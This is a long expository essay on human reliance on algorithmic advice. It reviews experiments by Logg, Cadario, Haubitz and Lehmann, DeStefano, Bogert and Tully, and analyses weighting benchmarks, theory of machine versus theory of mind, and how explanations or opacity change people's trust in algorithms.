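Logg and colleagues designed the experiment with 671 people to test whether people give algorithms too much weight or too little. Some participants read that the advice came from one person, chosen at random from 314 who had taken part in an earlier study. Others read that it came from an algorithm "based on estimates of 314 participants".

Two people from the same pool should average their estimates, so the right weight for one person's advice is 0.5. The algorithm's advice was an average of 314 people's estimates, which is so much more accurate than one person's estimate that, according to the researchers, participants should have adopted it in place of their own, giving it a weight of 1. Participants gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, falling short of the benchmarks by 0.26 and 0.66. The article prints the shortfalls in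 the same format as the weights, so a reader could easily mistake 0.66 for the weight given to the algorithm.

It may seem risky to set the benchmark at 1, because averaging does not remove a bias that the whole crowd shares. The effect on the right weight depends on whether the participant shares the bias too. Let b be the bias, and let σ be the standard deviation of the personal errors that individuals make on top of it. If a participant with the same bias gives the average of n people a weight of w, her expected squared error is

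b² + (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²/n

Her own estimate and the crowd's are both off by b, so her final estimate will be too, whatever weight she chooses. The bias makes her less accurate but does not change the best weight, which is n/(n + 1). For 314 people that is 314/315, or 0.997.

The benchmark does fall if she is free of the crowd's bias. The best weight is then

w* = σ² / (σ² + b² + σ²/n)

Suppose people's personal errors in guessing someone's weight are typically 20 pounds. A crowd bias of 10 pounds reduces the best weight to give the crowd's average to 0.80, and a bias of 20 pounds reduces it to 0.50. The 0.34 that participants used would be right only if the crowd were biased by about 28 pounds and the participant did not share that bias. In the photograph experiment, the crowd's average was off by one pound.

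A benchmark close to 1 is therefore reasonable for a typical participant, and people gave the algorithm much too little weight. This was not necessarily irrational, because the description never said that the algorithm averaged the 314 estimates, and someone who did not know how it used them had some reason to be cautious. Still, people barely responded to what they did know, giving the algorithm's advice only 0.1 more weight than one person's when they should have given it 0.5 more.

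### Did Logg claim that mystery makes people over-rely?

Logg's published results do not support the idea, sometimes linked to her name, that people give algorithmic advice too much weight because they find it incomprehensible. Where Logg and colleagues could calculate the right weight, people gave the algorithm too little. Participants in the first weight experiment also moved less than halfway towards a nearly perfect average of 415 people's guesses.

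A weaker version of the idea may still be true: people under-weight all advice, but discount an algorithm's less than a person's because they don't understand how the algorithm works. Testing this would require giving people the same advice with the same label while varying how well they understood the process, which none of the 2019 experiments did. Logg and colleagues list among their highlights that people appreciate algorithmic advice "despite blindness to algorithm's process". This means that not understanding the algorithm didn't put people off, whereas the popular version of the idea is that it attracted them.

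Logg's other accounts of her work also do not make the stronger claim that mystery increases people's reliance on algorithms. In the abstract of her working paper, she identifies the subjectivity of the decision as the mechanism behind reliance. In her interview with the McDonough School of Business, she presents the framework as a way to study what people expect of algorithms. The abstract of *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, by Burton, Stein and Jensen, is about why people reject good algorithms and does not mention the idea.

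The closest passage comes at the end of the 2019 article, where Logg and colleagues worry that people let technology direct their attention and spending but "rarely bother to understand those systems", which leaves them open to manipulation. This is a warning about what can happen when people rely on technology they do not understand, though a reader could easily mistake it for an explanation of why they rely on it.

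One result also counts against the weaker version. In the first weight experiment, participants took an 11-question numeracy test. Those with higher scores gave the algorithm's advice more weight (a correlation of 0.21), while among participants given human advice the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant. If people were drawn to the algorithm because it was mysterious, those most comfortable with calculations should have given its advice the least weight. They may instead have better understood why a calculation based on many guesses would be accurate. But numeracy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in weight, and it is not the same as understanding a particular algorithm.

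In the experiment with national security professionals, however, people who were more certain that they knew what an algorithm was took less advice. This would support the mystery account if it applied only to algorithmic advice, but Logg and colleagues report it for both kinds of advice combined, so it may mean that confident people take less advice of either kind.

The researchers thought that learning how an algorithm works might increase appreciation, since many algorithms have excellent records. But they also thought it "easy to imagine" that some information would reduce appreciation. Complex algorithms are hard to follow, and an explanation of how a linear model minimises its squared error might give people more doubts, especially if they are bad with numbers.

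This remark implies that people could trust an algorithm more before an explanation than after it. Logg and colleagues imagine people losing trust because the explanation is incomprehensible, however, so the remark is not clear support for the mystery account. They were speculating and did not test this. The preliminary findings in *In Praise of Computation* are more encouraging. Many people shifted towards algorithms after learning something about them, although many others did not change their minds. But learning a fact or two about an algorithm is much easier than following its mathematics, and the two could have opposite effects on trust.

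## How far the comparison with theory of mind holds

If theory of machine resembles theory of mind, people's skill at inferring others' mental states might also help them understand machines. Whether it helps depends on how people make those inferences.

### Theory and simulation

Psychologists have two main accounts. According to theory-theory, people hold an informal theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and they work backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that probably caused it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that researchers have expressed this as Bayesian inference. Suppose a loan officer sees a colleague reject an applicant who reports a high income. The officer thinks her colleague suspects 20% of such applicants of inflating the figure, and that he rejects 90% of those he suspects and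 10% of those he believes. The probability that he suspected this one is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Her theory of how his mind works lies in the 90% and the 10%, which link what he believes to what he does.

According to the simulation account, she needs no such theory. She imagines having her colleague's information and aims, notices what she would decide, and assumes he would decide the same. This works as long as their minds are similar and she sets aside whatever she knows that he doesn't.

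If the bank replaces the colleague with an algorithm, the officer mostly can't use simulation. She can work through a short formula by hand, but then she is following its procedure, not using her own judgment as a stand-in for it. She can do neither with a large neural network. She can still use a theory by replacing the 90% and the 10% with beliefs about how the algorithm responds to different applicants. But she has had a lifetime of practice with people, while her theory of the algorithm may come from a training session and a few news stories.

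Hu and colleagues mention a third possibility, that people link what they observe directly to a mental state without theorising or simulating. This applies easily to machines. An officer who has watched the algorithm reject most self-employed applicants will expect it to reject the next one, even if she doesn't know why.

In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) asked 317 people about a bus company on trial for causing the death of a woman's dog. Participants rated how likely a computer judge, a human judge and they themselves would be to convict, on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.30 for the computer, 4.61 for the human judge and 4.36 for themselves. The last two did not differ significantly, as we would expect if participants simulated the human judge. Participants clearly did not expect the computer to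 decide as they would. But they could have given the same ratings by using a theory of how human judges decide, so the result is stronger evidence against simulation for the computer than for simulation for the human judge.

People may still use simulation where it doesn't apply. In-Mind describes treating AI like a person as a "coping strategy", in which people who can't see how a system works use the most familiar comparison they have.

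### Dennett's three stances

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which Logg and colleagues cite, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Suppose the officer's bank uses a simple credit-scoring model. It starts each applicant at 300 points, adds 2 points for every $1,000 of annual income, subtracts 40 for every missed payment in the past two years, and approves anyone with at least 400.

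Using the physical stance, the officer would predict the score from the state of the computer's circuits and the laws of physics. In principle this would work even if a chip were faulty, but nobody could do it in practice.

From the design stance, she assumes that the model works as its designers intended. She predicts that an applicant who earns $70,000 and has missed no payments will score 300 + 140 = 440, so the model will approve him. Her prediction will be wrong if the software has a bug.

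From the intentional stance, she treats the model as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. She predicts that it will approve him because it "wants" to avoid defaults and "believes" that people on high incomes repay their loans. She reaches the right answer without knowing about the points. But the same reasoning fails for an applicant who earns $40,000 and has a million dollars in savings. A rational lender who wanted to avoid defaults would approve this applicant, but the model has no field for savings, so it gives her 380 points and turns her down.

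The intentional stance works much better with a chess program, Dennett's own example. Hardly anyone could work out a strong program's next move from its code, but a player who sees that one move wins the game can expect the program to make it. The stance works to the extent that a machine behaves like a rational agent with the relevant information, as a chess program does with the whole board as its input. The credit model's only inputs are two facts about a person's life.

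The design stance also has limits when people apply it to a neural network. Unlike the credit model's designers, who chose its rules, a neural network's designers choose how to train it and often cannot say what rules it has learned. People who assume the network works as designed may be able to predict little more than that it will usually do well on cases like those in its training data.

So the officer has to choose a stance before she can reason from it. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, similarly divide mind-reading into deciding whether and how deeply to think about another agent's mental states, and then drawing the correct inference. They and Hu and colleagues study machines that model minds, but the division also applies to people who use machines. An officer who expects the model to take savings into account may be reasoning well about what a sensible lender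 would do, but she is wrong to treat the model as a sensible lender.

### Beliefs about machines and skill at reading them

The analogy with theory of mind can mean two things. In Logg's descriptive sense, anyone with beliefs about how algorithms work has a theory of machine, even if those beliefs are wrong. But theory of mind is also a skill that people can be good or bad at, and psychologists test children for it. In that sense, a person has a theory of machine only to the extent that she can infer how a system reached a particular output.

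English and colleagues studied theory of machine in the descriptive sense. The judges in their study were imaginary, so predictions about them could not be right or wrong. They tested whether people expect computers to treat two kinds of evidence alike. In one condition of the bus case, a witness who was right 85% of the time blamed the Blue company. In the other, the only evidence was that Blue owned 85% of the area's buses. Earlier research had found that people are more willing to convict on a witness's word than on such a base rate, even when they think the two make guilt equally likely.

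In the first four experiments, participants expected both the human and the computer judge to favour the witness over the base rate, and expected the computer to be more likely to convict regardless of the evidence. The fifth experiment used a written story about a taxi company, without the cartoon images of the earlier ones. Participants again expected the human judge to favour the witness, but expected the computer to weigh the two equally. They also expected the computer to be more likely than the human to punish the company for running a woman over (by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale) and to reward it for rushing an injured woman to hospital (by 0.50).

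A sixth experiment confirmed that the images caused the difference. When shown the images, participants no longer expected the computer to be less sensitive than the human to the type of evidence. If a few cartoons can change what people expect of a computer, people may be forming part of their theory of machine on the spot rather than relying on settled beliefs.

Testing theory of machine as a skill requires a right answer, which is easier to find for a machine than for a person. A researcher can change one fact about an applicant, run the model again and see whether the score changes. A person who decided the same case again with one fact changed would remember the first decision, which could affect the second.

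Researchers usually test the skill by asking people to predict a model's outputs, but someone can do this well without understanding the process. LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts* explains that several algorithms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Suppose one credit model rejects people with low incomes and another rejects people from certain postcodes, where almost everyone has a low income. An officer who believes that her bank uses income will predict either model almost perfectly, but she will be wrong about the postcode model when a well-paid surgeon applies from one of those postcodes. A good test therefore has to include cases like the surgeon's, where the possible processes give different answers.

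Hu and colleagues make a similar point about theory of mind with an imaginary robot that touches its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. In the mirror test, an animal or child with a dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by reaching for the dot. The robot would pass this test without recognising anything.

### A false-belief task for machines

The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne task. In the version Hu and colleagues describe, Sally leaves a sandwich on a table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. Participants are asked where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. To answer the second question correctly, they have to reason from what Sally knows instead of what they know.

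A version for machines could use the credit model. An applicant earned $70,000 until last week, when he lost his job. The loan officer knows this, but the bank's file does not yet show it. She has to say whether he can afford the loan and what the model will decide. He probably can't afford it, but the model will give him 440 points and approve him. If she predicts a rejection, she has used her own knowledge instead of the model's input.

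One case isn't enough, because an officer who thinks the model approves everybody would also get it right. The table adds two more.

| Case | What the officer knows | What the model receives | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated file | Applicant has lost his $70,000 job | Income of $70,000, no missed payments | 440 points, approve |
| Updated file | Applicant has lost his $70,000 job | Income of $0, no missed payments | 300 points, reject |
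| No field for the fact | Applicant earns $70,000, and the bank wrongly recorded two missed payments | Income of $70,000, two missed payments | 360 points, reject |

An officer who always predicts what she would decide herself will get only the middle case right.

The third case also shows where a machine differs from Sally. Anyone could correct Sally's belief by telling her where the sandwich is. The officer can write in the file that the missed payments were the bank's mistake, but this model does not take comments as input, so its decision will not change. Sally also knows that she has been out of the room and might ask whether anything has moved, whereas the credit model processes an old file exactly as it would a new one.

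This skill helps the officer decide how much weight to give the model. In a similar case that Meehl described in 1954, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the forecaster knows that he has just broken his leg. Someone who knows an important fact that an algorithm lacks has good reason to overrule it, however accurate it usually is. But she needs to know that the algorithm lacks that fact. If the file is up to date, the 300 points already reflect the lost job, and an officer who marks the applicant down for it will count it twice.

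So knowing an algorithm's input can help a person decide when to rely on it, even if she knows little about its process. But she may overrule it too often by mistaking ordinary cases for broken-leg exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, which makes their predictions less accurate overall than the formula's.

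### Does an algorithm have beliefs to infer?

Sally believes that the sandwich is on the table, but it is less clear whether the credit model believes anything about the applicant's income or just has a number in a field. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to machines was legitimate and useful. According to *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, he thought this required new definitions of mental concepts, and a later writer defines "belief" as a "model of the environment". Dennett went further and held that anything whose behavior the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs in the full sense. Critics reply that this confuses a useful way of talking about a machine with a fact about it.

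For the false-belief task, it hardly matters who is right, because the officer will make the same prediction whether she asks what the model believes or what is in the file. Questions about intentions are harder to replace. The credit model has no motives, but the people who built it do, and an officer who wonders whether its scores serve the bank or the customer has to consider their motives.

Logg's definition avoids the problem because an algorithm can have an input, a process and an output without having any beliefs. Logg and colleagues say they were not testing how people attribute human judgment to algorithms. *Lay Theories About Artificial Versus Artificial Intelligence* uses the concept more broadly, to include ascribing thought processes or mental states to algorithms. How far people do this is a separate empirical question, which psychologists have studied as "mind perception".

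In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time, on one of 18 mental capacities. The psychologists concluded from 2,399 completed surveys that people perceive minds along two dimensions. Agency covers capacities such as self-control and morality, and experience covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and joy. One character was a robot. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* reports that people rated it below adult humans on both dimensions, especially experience.

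People still attribute less of a mind to newer AI systems than to humans. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities. On average, they placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency, and rated ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure or pain than a rock.

These ratings do not show how much people will rely on a system's advice. People often follow an algorithm's forecast, such as one of the music charts, more than a person's, and they may even trust an algorithm because they think it has no feelings to distort its judgment. In two studies in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants consistently saw AI as deciding by reason and humans as deciding by emotion. This belief about process could make people trust a machine more with a sales forecast and less with a decision that seems to call for sympathy.

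### Algorithms differ more than people do

People differ in knowledge, taste and temperament, but they see, remember and want things in broadly similar ways. A child who learns that people look for things where they last saw them can apply this to nearly everyone she meets. No comparable generalization holds across an average of 314 guesses, a credit model with three rules and a neural network trained on billions of documents. Someone who learns that the credit model ignores written comments would be badly wrong to assume the same of a chatbot.

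People seem to recognise at least some of these differences. *Unveiling the Mind of the Machine* (Clegg, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2024) compared products, such as robot vacuum cleaners and smart refrigerators, whose algorithms could learn and adapt with products whose algorithms were entirely pre-programmed. Across six studies, consumers generally preferred the adaptive products, but the preference depended on how many different solutions they expected the product to provide. Perceived creativity and predictability explained the results. In an earlier conference version with the same title (Hofstetter, Clegg and colleagues, 2021), people saw pre-programmed algorithms as less creative but more predictable.

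A single fact about the process was therefore enough to change what people expected of the output. This was reasonable, since fixed rules usually produce more consistent behavior than rules that change. But people can think a product is predictable without being able to predict it. A pre-programmed vacuum cleaner with thousands of rules might surprise its owner every day, while an adaptive one might settle into a routine she soon learns. Clegg and colleagues measured what consumers believed and preferred, which is theory of machine in the descriptive sense.

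### Other people are black boxes too

The contrast between transparent people and opaque machines is also too simple. Logg and colleagues point out that an expert's mind will remain a black box to the people who take the expert's advice. They suggest comparing theory of machine with a "theory of expertise", meaning people's beliefs about what expertise is and how it improves advice. A patient who accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan usually cannot say which features of the image mattered, and the radiologist may not be able to either. The patient relies on a general belief that years of training make such readings accurate. Her belief that an algorithm is accurate because it has learned from a million scans would be similar.

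*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) provides evidence that people judge algorithms and other people in similar ways. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw relevant information, such as star ratings, and information that should not have affected their ratings, such as a photograph showing a driver's age and gender or a name suggesting a host's race. The researchers then showed each participant a summary of ratings, described either as the participant's own or as those of an algorithm trained on the participant's ratings. They explained how a bias might have affected the ratings and asked participants to judge how much it had.

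Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the two sets were identical. They saw as much bias in an algorithm trained on their decisions as in other participants' decisions. The effect was specific to influences that people would want to disown. Participants thought race had affected the algorithm more than it had affected them, but they did not think this about star ratings.

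In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge says people see bias more readily in an algorithm's decisions than in their own because they use different evidence. When people check their own decisions for bias, they ask themselves whether they were thinking about race or gender, and usually don't remember doing so. They can't look inside an algorithm or another person, so they examine the decisions, where a pattern is harder to explain away. He adds that people also find it less threatening to see bias in an algorithm than in themselves.

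People who see more bias do not necessarily see it more accurately. Some participants earned a bonus if their judgment matched that of an outside observer, another participant who had seen the same decisions, but the observer could be wrong too. The final experiment is more informative. Participants could correct their own ratings, which the researchers attributed either to them or to an algorithm. They made more corrections when they thought the ratings were an algorithm's, and this made the ratings less biased. In this case, people examined the decisions more critically because they couldn't see how an algorithm had reached them, although the researchers had told them what to look for.

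## Whether an incomprehensible process raises or lowers reliance

People who cannot follow how an algorithm works might avoid its advice because they cannot check it, or they might defer to it because they take its complexity as a sign of quality. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) describe building a tool for a large equipment manufacturer to manage its stock of spare parts. The company expected avoidance, so it decided to show its planners how the tool worked to get them to follow it more closely. The planners liked this, but nobody knew whether it changed how closely they followed the tool.

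### Reasons to defer and reasons to avoid

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, writing about intellectuals rather than machines, argues in *The Guru Effect* (2010) that readers of obscure but admired thinkers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". A reader who can't make sense of a passage may conclude that it is nonsense or that the idea is too deep for her, and the second will seem more likely if she already trusts the author. Sperber thinks this deference can become excessive across a whole population of readers, presumably because each one takes the others' admiration as further evidence.

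Obscurity also makes readers more dependent on the author's reputation. Martin, Summerville and Wickline (2017), in *Persuasion and Pragmatics*, summarise current theories of persuasion as predicting that people who think carefully about a message respond more to its arguments than to the credibility of its source. A reader who cannot follow the arguments has little except the source's credibility by which to judge the message.

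Few forecasting algorithms have a guru's reputation, but people may still treat complexity as evidence. Suppose a manager believes that half of all forecasting algorithms are good, and that 80% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones are complicated. If she learns that an algorithm is complicated, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%

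If she learns that it is simple, the probability falls to 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. Her reasoning is sound, but she may be wrong about the 80% and the 40% it depends on. The formulas that outperformed experts in the studies Meehl and Dawes collected were often very simple.

People have reason to avoid a process they cannot follow, because they cannot tell whether it suits their case and will struggle to defend the decision if it turns out badly.

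An algorithm can be incomprehensible because nobody has described it or because the description is too hard to follow. The manager's reasoning applies only when she knows the algorithm is complicated. If she knows nothing about it, she has to rely on what she expects of algorithms in general.

### Jokes and moles

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, compared a computer system with human recommenders at predicting which jokes people would find funny. They used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to the *Forbes* article that *It's No Joke* quotes. The system predicted better than strangers, friends and family did, but people were averse to relying on it, partly because they believed that the way humans recommend jokes is easier to understand.

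In this study, a husband was no better than a computer at predicting what his wife would find funny. He may also be unable to explain how he makes his predictions. She may feel that she understands his recommendation only because she can imagine making one herself.

Cadario and colleagues tested whether people have the same false sense of understanding about doctors. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, because people think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. For example, most people feel they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it.

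Their measure relies on that discovery. As Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes it, participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process, wrote an explanation of it, and rated their understanding again. A fall in the rating suggests that the first one was inflated.

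In the figures that Cadario and colleagues first presented, people's average rating of how well they understood the dermatologist's method fell from 5.08 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale. For the algorithm, it fell only from 3.99 to 3.83, which was not a significant change. People already knew they didn't understand the algorithm, but they didn't notice how little they knew about the dermatologist's method until they tried to explain it.

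Trying to explain reduced the gap between the two from 1.09 points to 0.69. The remaining gap could be a real difference in understanding, since most people have seen a doctor look at a mole, or it could be an illusion that persisted after one attempt at an explanation. The experiment can't settle this, because both ratings measure how well people feel they understand, and nobody tested what they knew.

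In later experiments, some participants saw a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm reached a diagnosis. One version showed a diagnosis based on a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Another showed an algorithm comparing a photograph of the mole with a library of benign and cancerous ones. Participants then rated how likely they were to use the service.

| Experiment | Provider | Felt understanding, without and with diagram | Willingness to use, without and with diagram |
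|---|---|---|---|
| One | Doctor | 5.31, 5.79 | 5.18, 5.32 |
| One | Algorithm | 4.20, 5.71 | 4.61, 5.31 |
| Another | Doctor | 5.20, 6.15 | 5.73, 6.07 |
| Another | Algorithm | 4.50, 5.92 | 4.66, 5.49 |

The diagrams made people feel that they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor. In one experiment, they became equally willing to use either. In the other, they still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points, so they must have had another objection to the algorithm besides feeling that they didn't understand it.

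Cadario and colleagues also ran two Google adverts for a real app that assesses skin cancer risk. One said that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other said that it checks how similar they are to cancerous moles in shape, size and colour. Over five days and 14,013 views, people clicked on the first advert 3.29% of the time and on the second 6.36%.

Few psychology experiments find that so few extra words double the rate of a real behaviour. But clicking on an advert is very different from trusting a diagnosis, and the second advert was also more specific, which might attract clicks whatever the product. The adverts did not offer a doctor as an alternative, so the result cannot show that people's illusions about doctors played any part.

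### When the algorithm turns out to be an average

Haubitz and colleagues found that an explanation can have the opposite effect. They asked 450 students in an operations management class about algorithmic advice on management decisions. About 94% wanted this advice, and about 95% wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

In an experiment in the same class, 541 students chose which bicycle parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit. All received the same optimal advice. Some learned that the algorithm ranked the parts by value relative to weight and kept adding the next best until it reached the limit. Those given this explanation adopted the advice in about 69% of rounds, compared with 77% among students who received no explanation. They also rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable.

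The students' answers to the survey don't necessarily contradict their behaviour. A person may want to know how an algorithm works to decide whether to ignore it. Here, though, the advice was always right, so the students had no good reason to ignore it.

In the main experiment, which used the judge-advisor design, 509 participants saw a graph of ten periods of demand for each of ten products and forecast the next period. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced the advice. Another learned that the algorithm averaged demand over the ten periods. A third read an explanation of a neural network, including the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast. The average and the network gave identical forecasts for all ten products, so every participant received the same advice.

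*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) is the journal version of the experiment and gives a more detailed breakdown of how people used the advice.

| | No description | Average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Forecasts where people ignored the advice | 23% | 42% | 20% |
| Forecasts where people adopted it fully | 19% | 17% | 28% |
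| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

Learning that the algorithm was an average nearly doubled the share of forecasts in which people ignored it and raised their average error by 21%. Learning that it was a neural network led them to give it more weight, but did not make their forecasts significantly more accurate.

All three groups gave the advice too little weight. Demand varied randomly around a constant level, so the average of the ten periods was the best available forecast. Participants had only the same ten numbers, and any unbiased forecast they made from them would amount to the average plus some noise of their own. Let σa² be the variance of the algorithm's error and τ² the variance of that noise. The variance of a participant's error is then σa² + τ², and the covariance of the two errors is σa². Putting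 these into the formula for the best weight gives

w* = (σa² + τ² − σa²) / (σa² + τ² + σa² − 2σa²) = τ² / τ² = 1

Participants should therefore have adopted the forecast completely, which would have given them an average error of 66 units. The neural network's description moved them closer to doing so, but for a poor reason, since the network did no better than the average.

Reliance apparently depended on what people learned about the algorithm's complexity. Compared with no description, both explanations made participants feel they understood the algorithm better, yet one lowered reliance and the other raised it. An attraction to mystery would not explain this result, because participants would then have relied most on the undescribed algorithm, which they felt they understood least.

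The manager's reasoning about good and poor algorithms fits this pattern. If people who know nothing about an algorithm think it might be simple or complicated, the weight they give it should lie between the weights they would give a simple one and a complicated one. The weight of 0.49 is about two-thirds of the way from 0.36 to 0.56. If people had only the average and the neural network in mind, they were behaving as if the chance of a complicated algorithm was about two in three. This would also explain why learning that the algorithm was simple had the larger effect, since they had thought this less likely.

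Participants also rated whether the algorithm's complexity was appropriate for the task, with 4 meaning "appropriate". Below 4, each point closer to "too simple" was associated with a drop of about 0.15 in the weight on advice. Above 4, the weight did not change significantly, a pattern Lehmann and colleagues call a plateau curve. However, they asked the question after people had made their final forecasts, so some who had ignored the advice may have justified doing so by calling the algorithm too simple.

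A second experiment by Lehmann and colleagues provides better evidence. They told all participants at the start that demand fluctuated around a constant level, which makes an average look like a sensible method. The more complicated algorithm was now a linear regression that tested for a trend. Participants gave the advice similar weight whether they learned about the average, the regression or nothing at all. The same disclosure about the average did not reduce reliance once people could see why a simple algorithm was enough.

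### Second-guessing a model one can follow

Professionals may have another reason to reject an algorithm they understand, because they can find fault with it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a multinational fashion company and 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the decisions under study.

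Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. They received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of the decisions, and from a machine learning model for the other half. The model used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays.

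The allocators accepted more of the machine learning model's recommendations than the simple model's. When the simple model recommended something unexpected, they tended to invent a reason why its inputs had produced a wrong answer, and then overruled it. They might have blamed a low recommendation on a week of bad weather. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because people believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

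The allocators had some reason for suspicion, since a model that uses only three weeks of sales data can't account for a coming holiday. But the poorer results suggest that they saw too many exceptions, like the clinicians Dawes, Faust and Meehl described.

This study is weaker evidence about opacity than the demand forecasts, because the two models also used different data and did not give identical recommendations. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine learning model. DeStefano et al. attribute its acceptance both to the colleagues' involvement and to the difficulty of questioning the model. An opaque model might have been accepted much less without that involvement. Accepting a model because colleagues endorsed it resembles the guru effect, in which people accept something they cannot follow because they trust those behind it.

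### Hard tasks and magic

People might defer to an algorithm because the task is too difficult for them, rather than because the algorithm is too difficult to understand. Bogert, Schecter and Watson tested this in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (2021), which reports three experiments with about 1,500 people. Participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. They then received advice from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

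In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm 0.11 more weight than the crowd on easy photographs, and the gap grew by 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, where each participant received both kinds of advice, the gap on easy photographs was not significant, but it again grew by about 0.04 on hard ones.

These results offer only limited support for deference. Participants also relied more on other people's guesses when the photographs were hard, by 0.13 in the first experiment, so most of the effect of difficulty was not specific to algorithms. Bogert and colleagues did not vary how much people knew about the algorithm either. A participant who cannot count 5,000 heads may assume that other people can't either but that software can. She could believe this about the algorithm's ability without finding the algorithm mysterious.

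*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) makes a more direct case that mystery increases reliance. The researchers gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and found that those with lower scores were typically more willing to use it. Among 234 undergraduates, lower scorers were more inclined to let a chatbot help write their assignments. Among 401 adults, lower scorers reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. By contrast, all 36 executives whom the researchers surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

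Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People may be amazed that a language model can write a poem unless they understand how it works and know that it needs no feelings to do so. In their fifth study, with 1,000 people, lower scorers considered AI more magical and felt more awe. They also feared its effects more and considered it less capable, so their enthusiasm did not come from a higher opinion of how well AI works.

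The explanation implies that the pattern should depend on the task, and in the seventh study it did. Lower scorers preferred AI more than higher scorers did for tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour. Higher scorers were keener on AI for tasks that don't, such as those requiring logic or calculation.

These studies do not prove that knowing less about AI makes people more enthusiastic about it, because the researchers measured people's knowledge and did not change it. In the study of undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, and those who failed tended to score lower on the AI test. Some of them may have been poorly motivated students who would welcome any help with an essay. The results among adults are harder to dismiss this way, since the relationship persisted when Tully and colleagues controlled for general knowledge and readiness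 to adopt technology.

These findings may be consistent with the joke study, in which people avoided an algorithm in a task that calls for a sense of humour. Yeomans and colleagues describe a general aversion, whereas Tully and colleagues compare people who know more about AI with people who know less. Most people may prefer a friend's joke recommendations to an algorithm's, but the preference may be weaker among those who know least about AI.

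### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Alternative to the algorithm | Measure | What went with more reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeomans and colleagues | Human recommenders | Preference | A process that seems easy to understand |
| Cadario and colleagues | A doctor | Stated willingness, clicks | A brief explanation |
| Haubitz and colleagues | One's own forecast | Weight on advice | A complicated method rather than a simple one |
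| DeStefano and colleagues | One's own judgment | Decisions at work | A model that is harder to interpret |
| Bogert and colleagues | One's own estimate | Weight on advice | A harder task |
| Tully and colleagues | A person, or no AI | Stated preference, reported use | Less knowledge of AI |

The evidence for avoidance comes from studies in which another person could do the job. In the experiments by Haubitz and DeStefano and their colleagues, people were instead deciding whether to revise their own judgment. This difference could matter because an allocator can compare a model's method with her own and decide that hers is better. A patient cannot diagnose her own mole, so a diagram can reassure her but gives her little to argue with.

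What people say they want also predicts their behaviour poorly, as the operations management students showed. However, the difference between stated intentions and behaviour cannot explain all the findings. A brief explanation still increased the behaviour measured with the Google adverts. Tully and colleagues mostly asked about preferences, and their respondents did not favour understanding.

The best way to reconcile these results is to suppose that an explanation increases reliance when the process seems adequate for the task and reduces it when the process seems too simple. In the diagrams that Cadario and colleagues used, the algorithm checked several features of a mole or compared it with a library of examples, and both methods look adequate for finding cancer. Haubitz and colleagues described an average, which looked inadequate for forecasting demand until people learned that demand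 had no trend.

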